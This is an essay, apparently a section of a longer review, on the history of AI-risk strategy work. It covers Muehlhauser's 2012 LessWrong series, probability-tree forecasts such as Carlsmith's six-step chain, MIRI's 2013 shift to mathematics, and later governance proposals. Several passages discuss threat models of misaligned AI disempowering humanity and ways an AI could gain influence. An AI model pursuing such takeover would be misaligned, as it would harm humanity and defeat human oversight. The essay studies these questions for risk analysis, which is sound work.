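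The same commenter doubted that anyone could estimate these probabilities. He argued that most random programs crash, and that an AI that improves itself has to get past many such obstacles, which depend on how it works. Intuitions about what a typical AI would want leave these obstacles out. This is a good reason to distrust a figure like .52, but it is an equally good reason to distrust the same judgment in words. People who said that unfriendly AI was much more likely than Friendly AI relied on the same intuitions, and with the tree they at least had to state how much more likely.

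Muehlhauser cautioned in the post that a model can be internally consistent but disconnected from the real world. In a later exchange with Wei Dai, he repeated a worry from the post's comments that "so many made-up probabilities" might not help. He thought the Singularity Institute and FHI were still at the qualitative stage that normally comes before quantitative work. But some smaller problems seemed ready for quantitative work to him, such as using data on how past technologies improved to forecast when AI and emulation would arrive.

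Wei Dai was less optimistic about the rest. He gave the example of a small team working on Friendly AI in secret and with limited time. There must be an upper limit on how confident such a team can reasonably be that its design is correct, and that limit matters a great deal to whether the plan is good. But he knew of no way to work out the limit other than to "make it up", and thought this problem alone could take several years.

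Armstrong had already advised against probabilities when asked in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity* how hard a takeoff would be. He said that there was little useful data and that people should use scenario planning instead. The institute's own researchers had argued for the opposite approach three years earlier.

### The institute's earlier models

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, gave two reasons why scenarios are a poor guide to AI. A few scenarios cannot cover the plausible outcomes because too many variables are uncertain. People, including experts, also put too much confidence in stories that are easy to picture, and so neglect the "everything else" that could surprise them.

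Their alternative was a website called The Uncertain Future. A group at the Singularity Institute built most of it in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009. Users draw a probability distribution for each variable instead of picking its most likely value. Separate questions cover how long computing power will keep growing at its historical pace, how much computing power a model of the brain would need, and the likelihood of a nuclear war or other major disruption. Users can consult experts' views on subjects they know little about. The site then combines the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a graph of variables that influence one another over time.

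This is a better forecasting tool than Muehlhauser's tree in several ways. It accounts for time, while the tree only considers what comes first, and it can include expert opinion. Rayhawk and colleagues report that many users found they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they thought most likely.

But the site answers a narrower question, which its introduction, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, gives as "When will human-level AI be invented?" A user could learn that AI was likely to arrive by a certain year without learning what to do about it. Rayhawk and colleagues noted that the same mathematics could include decisions, and hoped to build a larger platform where people could add to each other's models. Anna Salamon made a separate model in MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work. Muehlhauser's tree was much cruder than the website, but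 he designed it to compare actions.

### Later models

The best-known successor is a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the case for AI risk into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary with an interactive version, lists them as follows:

1. It becomes possible by 2070 to build AI that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, can plan and has an accurate picture of the world: 65 percent.
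2. People have incentives to build it: 80 percent.
3. Building systems with the right goals is much harder than building ones that only seem to have them: 40 percent.
4. Some systems with the wrong goals do at least a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
5. Such systems permanently disempower humanity: 40 percent.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith no longer fully endorses the numbers. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12 percent, and lowering each by ten gives less than 2 percent. Few people could be confident that their own estimates were accurate to within ten points.

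Carlsmith improves on the 2012 tree mainly by arguing for each number at length, so a critic can dispute a particular step. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, part of a thesis on automating such work, cites this as one reason software can extract the structure and probabilities from his text and turn them into a graph. The graph that LessWrong's readers asked for is therefore now fairly easy to produce, at least from an argument as orderly as Carlsmith's.

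The problem of mixed categories remains. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* discusses why the fourth step is hard to estimate. In some futures, people already have well-behaved AI to defend them. In others, early accidents have led to a strong response, or a dangerous system appears so suddenly that nobody can react. An estimate has to weight the chance of serious damage in each future by how likely that future is. A single figure of 65 percent doesn't show these separate judgments. The post also reports that experts asked for the same probability commonly disagree.

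*We made a map of the doom debate* (2026) describes an interactive tree that separates more of these routes and lets users enter their own probabilities. Most nodes show two figures: the probability of reaching that branch and suffering a catastrophe there, and the probability of catastrophe if the branch has already been reached. This avoids the confusion in Muehlhauser's third tree. The map also runs the sensitivity test he wanted by calculating how much the overall risk changes with each of the user's answers.

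Even so, the tree's branch for danger from a single dominant AI includes both an AI that takes over human decisions and one that gives dangerous weapons to a rogue nation. Preventing the first is mostly a technical problem, while preventing the second also depends on who controls the AI. A commenter on *We made a map of the doom debate* thought that two of the map's last nodes, about what the AI knows and believes, were irrelevant to the risk. His own estimate depended most on questions such as whether governments would agree on a treaty strong enough to ban dangerous AI.

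*Are we locked into p doom* describes other attempts to draw such a tree, and gives up on the numbers for the time being. Every attempt led to arguments about definitions, such as what counts as a goal and whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people is misaligned. The trees grew to more than a dozen nodes, full of conceptual claims that nobody could check. The post concludes that probabilities for such claims are "just intuitions cosplaying in mathematical structure". This is a stronger version of Muehlhauser's worry about made-up numbers, because better data would not help two people who mean different things by the same node.

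Sensitivity tests also don't settle which intervention to fund. Because Carlsmith's chain multiplies its probabilities, a one-point change matters most in the steps with the lowest ones, the third and the fifth. This is true even if those steps are impossible to influence. Ranking interventions would still require estimating how much a given sum of money could change each probability, as in the example of the private push.

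## Why it stopped and what took its place

Muehlhauser never announced that the series was over. In a comment from about August 2012, he gave reasons for pausing it but still expected to continue. He never resumed it, and the reasons have to be inferred from what he and the institute did next.

### The pause in 2012

The earliest clue concerns the probability tree. A reader who had hoped to see more of the tree quoted Muehlhauser as writing that this was "much too large a project for me to undertake now". The sentence is not in the current post, so it probably comes from an earlier version. It explains why he never built the full model, but not why he wrote nothing further on topics such as confinement, which he could have discussed without the model.

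In May 2012 Muehlhauser proposed a still larger project in *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, an online encyclopedia of more than a hundred articles by selected authors. He put the cost at $462,000 over two years: $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for part-time researchers and writers, and $30,000 for the site. The staff figure may be far too low, because he assumed 80 hours of staff time a week for 24 months but counted only 1,920 hours, which is 80 hours a month. He wanted the wiki because most research on AI risk existed only in the heads and private documents of a few people, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Armstrong and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute.

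Wei Dai preferred to see those people's ideas in blog posts or papers, written as concisely as possible. He had noticed that Muehlhauser's series on metaethics and AI strategy laid out the basics but petered out before "getting to the good stuff", and he did not want the institute to repeat this on a larger scale. He also suggested improving LessWrong's existing wiki. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) reports that the institute did that first, but as preparation for the scholarly version.

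The wiki proposal was part of a new series on what donations to the institute could buy. In another post in that series, "Strategic research on AI risk" (June 2012), Muehlhauser wrote that FHI probably had the advantage in strategic research. That is a reason for donors to fund such research at FHI. It may also have been a reason for him to spend his own time on other things, but this is an inference.

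In LessWrong's *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4*, Wei Dai asked why the institute and the site had not produced any good strategists. Someone close to the institute had told Wei Dai that strategy work there was going in circles. Muehlhauser replied that two of the institute's most knowledgeable strategists had become unavailable, since Anna Salamon was launching the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and Shulman had taken unpaid leave. He said he had not continued his own series because he had other priorities and because, by then, going further would be "a lot of work" without clear write-ups of the standard material. He expected continuing to be easier once the wikis were ready.

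He also accepted that strategy was "bogged down", though he thought the situation was improving. When Wei Dai asked how long it would take to produce a document arguing for one specific strategy, Muehlhauser pointed to Bostrom's book and to the scholarly wiki. He thought a first version of the wiki could be ready within two years but was not confident it would be.

His second reason fits the series well. In the introduction, Muehlhauser referred readers elsewhere for the case that AI is dangerous, and he would have had to explain a lot of unpublished reasoning before he could seriously compare interventions. But MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) does not list the scholarly wiki among its publications, so at least part of what he was waiting for did not appear.

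### The turn to mathematics

In April 2013 the institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced that it would do less public outreach and put its research effort mainly into the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI 2013). It made this decision after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. One such mathematical problem is how a machine that reasons by proof can trust an improved version of itself.

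MIRI still valued strategic research "if it is of high quality", and planned for Shulman to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. It gave three reasons for making it a minority of the budget:

- Few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute, and newcomers could not easily catch up because so little was in writing.
- MIRI had an advantage over others in Friendly AI theory, thanks to Yudkowsky.
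- Mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's assumptions about AI. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog.

MIRI also cut expository research, which explains existing work. It expected Bostrom's book and a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy to cover much of this material. The new plan does not mention Muehlhauser's series, but it left little room for more of it, since most of what he had published in the series was exposition.

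Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote five of the nine long analysis posts that MIRI lists and ten of the fourteen short ones. By his figures for how long such posts typically take, those fifteen took between 100 and 550 hours. Several address questions from his 2012 list, including when AI will arrive and how well policy-makers will handle it. He was still doing strategic analysis, but no longer writing it as a connected series that would build up to a comparison of interventions.

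By early 2014 Muehlhauser had also become more pessimistic about what such research could find. He thought most of the easy insights about superintelligence had already been found, and that it might take "10 PhD theses worth of work" to get a 2:1 update on an important strategic variable. A 2:1 update comes from evidence that is twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false, and would raise someone's confidence from 50 percent to 67 percent.

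Ten doctoral theses are a lot of work for one of the 25 questions, but they could still be worth it. In the worked example of the private push, the better investment changes when the chance that emulation ends well passes 60 percent. An update from 50 to 67 percent would therefore reverse a decision about $30 billion, and ten theses cost far less than that. Muehlhauser similarly concluded that people should accept the difficulty and "try harder", but he wanted others to do most of the work. MIRI would explain what it already knew and describe open questions for outside researchers.

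### The 2013 exchange with Wei Dai

In September 2013 Wei Dai criticised the shift to mathematics in a long exchange on LessWrong. He thought MIRI's workshops could do harm, because people who came for Friendly AI might move on to problems that help anyone build an AGI. He argued that strategy didn't have this drawback, but that MIRI was making "almost no efforts" to interest people in it.

Muehlhauser denied this, first pointing out that he "began writing" the series, which was weak evidence because he had added nothing to it for seventeen months. His other examples were better. MIRI had paid Shulman for years to work mostly on strategy, most of its publications were about strategy, and Muehlhauser was interviewing experts on the subject for its blog. Wei Dai admitted that he followed LessWrong more closely than that blog.

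#### What does an insight cost?

Muehlhauser argued that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their colleagues had found most of the easy insights over the previous fifteen years. Bostrom's book had taken many person-years, and Muehlhauser was not sure it contained any strategic ideas that were new to insiders.

Wei Dai answered that he found strategic posts fairly easy to write and that readers liked them. Muehlhauser suspected that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of the ideas in those posts. He said that people in MIRI's strategy meetings quickly got to arguments that some of them had known for five years or more and that he had never seen in writing.

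Muehlhauser meant ideas that nobody had thought of, while Wei Dai meant ideas that the public could read, so both can be right. Muehlhauser's account of the meetings supports Wei Dai's case, because if so much of what insiders knew was unpublished, an outsider could add a great deal to public knowledge without discovering anything new.

#### Who should write it down?

Wei Dai called it crazy that a few people had thought all this through and never published it. Muehlhauser agreed, and said he had tried many ways to get their ideas written up. Paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up the notes had mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing, and he had an organisation to run. Yudkowsky and Shulman also had other good uses for their time. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, for example, was the most common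 way that new donors and workshop participants said they had found MIRI.

Wei Dai replied that these failures were a reason to stop waiting for the insiders. He thought other people should redo the work in public, and that MIRI should help them with workshops and encouragement. He added that private reasoning was not a good guide even for MIRI, since no outsider could check it. He also thought Muehlhauser discouraged newcomers by telling them they had to catch up with knowledge they could not read.

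Muehlhauser had made his best reply to this the year before. Whenever he said the institute needed strategists, he heard from people who had thought about the subject for a month and read fewer than 100 pages. He couldn't tell whether someone was any good until they had read 500 pages and talked regularly with experts for months, whereas a mathematician could prove useful quickly. This is a real problem, but it applies mainly to people MIRI might hire or train. As somebody in the 2012 thread pointed out, an open forum spreads the work of judging contributions over many readers. Insiders might still not bother to correct outsiders' mistakes, and readers would then have trouble telling a new idea from one with a well-known flaw.

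#### Can technical work answer strategic questions?

Muehlhauser also expected MIRI to learn about strategy from doing the mathematics. By trying to solve parts of Friendly AI, it would find out how hard the problem was, what kinds of researchers it needed, which parts it could hand to others and which it should keep secret. He compared MIRI to a new business, which should do some analysis but eventually has to start building the product.

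Wei Dai asked what MIRI had learned so far. Muehlhauser replied "Very little", because the work was new. Wei Dai thought this was an expensive and possibly harmful way to gather information. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it attracted many people to the problem of Friendly AI and then decided that it was too dangerous to attempt. Muehlhauser passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them talk in person a few days later.

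If the institute later gave up on building a Friendly AI because of technical difficulty, that supports Muehlhauser's claim that technical work can settle a strategic question. But if the earlier arguments against the plan were good enough, as *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* holds, public debate might have reached the answer sooner and with fewer resources.

The exchange led Muehlhauser to promise "quick and dirty" thoughts on one issue within days. He observed that a quick sketch takes much less effort than a well-referenced analysis and is often enough to start a useful debate. The resulting September 2013 post, on intelligence amplification, was more an experiment with lower standards than a return to the original plan. He added no further posts to the series, but the experiment suggests that he thought his scholarly standards had slowed his work on strategy.

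### The works that replaced it

Two works did much of what the series had promised. One of them, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), which MIRI published, surveys proposals for dealing with the danger. It sorts them into actions by society, external constraints on an AI, and designs meant to make an AI safe from within. The survey covers the interventions that Muehlhauser's introduction had referred to only as "and others" after naming four.

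Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took over the larger job of explaining the problem and its strategic implications. It argues at length about takeoff speed, oracles, methods of control and whether brain emulation should come first, which Muehlhauser had only listed as questions. MIRI contributed more than 100 hours of comments on the drafts. The book does not compare how much good different interventions would do per dollar donated, and its last chapter recommends more strategic analysis.

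Muehlhauser had planned to publish short descriptions of research projects once the book was out, partly because graduate students kept asking MIRI what they could work on. He published a new list of strategic questions in 2014. He and Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also worked on detailed plans for single projects. Their *Project guide* suggests how a researcher might catalogue the ways a highly capable AI could gain influence over world affairs. Unlike the 2012 questions, it discusses who should do the project and where it might be publishable.

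Several groups used the 2014 list:

- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, acknowledges Muehlhauser's list of projects in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*.
- MIRI's reading group on Bostrom's book took its research suggestions for one chapter "almost entirely" from Muehlhauser's list, according to *Superintelligence 8: Cognitive Superpowers*.
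- AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a January 2015 workshop on futures with many powerful AIs, refers readers to it for more ideas.

All three credit the later list. Muehlhauser may have started from his 2012 questions when he wrote it, but no source shows this.

Other lists resemble the 2012 one, though there is no evidence that they drew on it. In 2020, AI Impacts published a list of questions that includes how fast AI will develop near human level, whether brain emulation will arrive before machine learning reaches that level, and whether neuroscience will play a large role. The last is close to Muehlhauser's question 15. In *Possible Empirical Investigations*, AI Impacts suggests answering it from the historical record. The group's impression is that neuroscience has contributed very little to AI so far, but it cautions that hindsight may distort this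 judgment. If the impression is right, there is less reason to fear that funding brain emulation would mostly speed up dangerous AI, though a much better understanding of the brain might contribute more than past discoveries did.

AI Impacts asks mostly about what will happen. Only one of its main questions is about the effects of present choices, while about half of Muehlhauser's were about what to do. The narrower focus makes the questions easier to research but leaves the choice of interventions to others. The lists also do little to rank their questions. AI Impacts calls its workshop list inclusive and not prioritised, and Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, chose questions largely by what seemed most important to one of them.

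### Muehlhauser's later views

Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy, where he worked on AI governance grants and had to choose which interventions to fund. In "A personal take on longtermist AI governance" (2021), he reported very little agreement about which intermediate goals would improve the outcome of advanced AI. An intermediate goal, such as a new regulation, matters only if it makes a good long-run outcome more likely. Nine years after the series began, even people who worked full-time on its central question had not settled it.

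Convergence Analysis, a research group, also says that people in AI governance lack the clarity to evaluate and choose between such options. It recommends scenario planning alongside forecasting, much as Armstrong did in 2012.

In 2023 Muehlhauser became somewhat more definite. His "12 tentative ideas for US AI policy" includes licensing the development of the most advanced models, tracking cutting-edge chips, and having a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. These ideas depend on the most capable AI needing enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count. Nobody on LessWrong had established in 2012 that it would need them. More strategic analysis then might have helped people prepare for several possible kinds of AI, but it could hardly have produced this list.

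### A strategic survey from 2025

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take up a question close to the one Muehlhauser borrowed from Wei Dai. They argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, leaving institutions built for a slower world no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Muehlhauser also ruled out trial and error, but he relied on an undefended assumption about takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires only that events move faster than governments can respond, even if no single machine suddenly takes over.

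They contribute most to question 11 of the 2012 agenda, on which problems people must solve and which they can leave to an AI. They argue that a superintelligence with good goals could handle some of the challenges, but that others would arrive too early or be too hard to reverse. The *Our research* page of Forethought, the institute that published the paper, lists new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral concern.

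This is a fuller answer than the 2012 threads gave, since participants there mostly assumed that a working Friendly AI would end the problem. It also complicates the comparison that Muehlhauser never reached. A donor who accepts the argument has to weigh technical safety research against work on dictatorship, space law and the rights of digital minds, and the paper does not estimate how much good a given sum would do in any of these areas.
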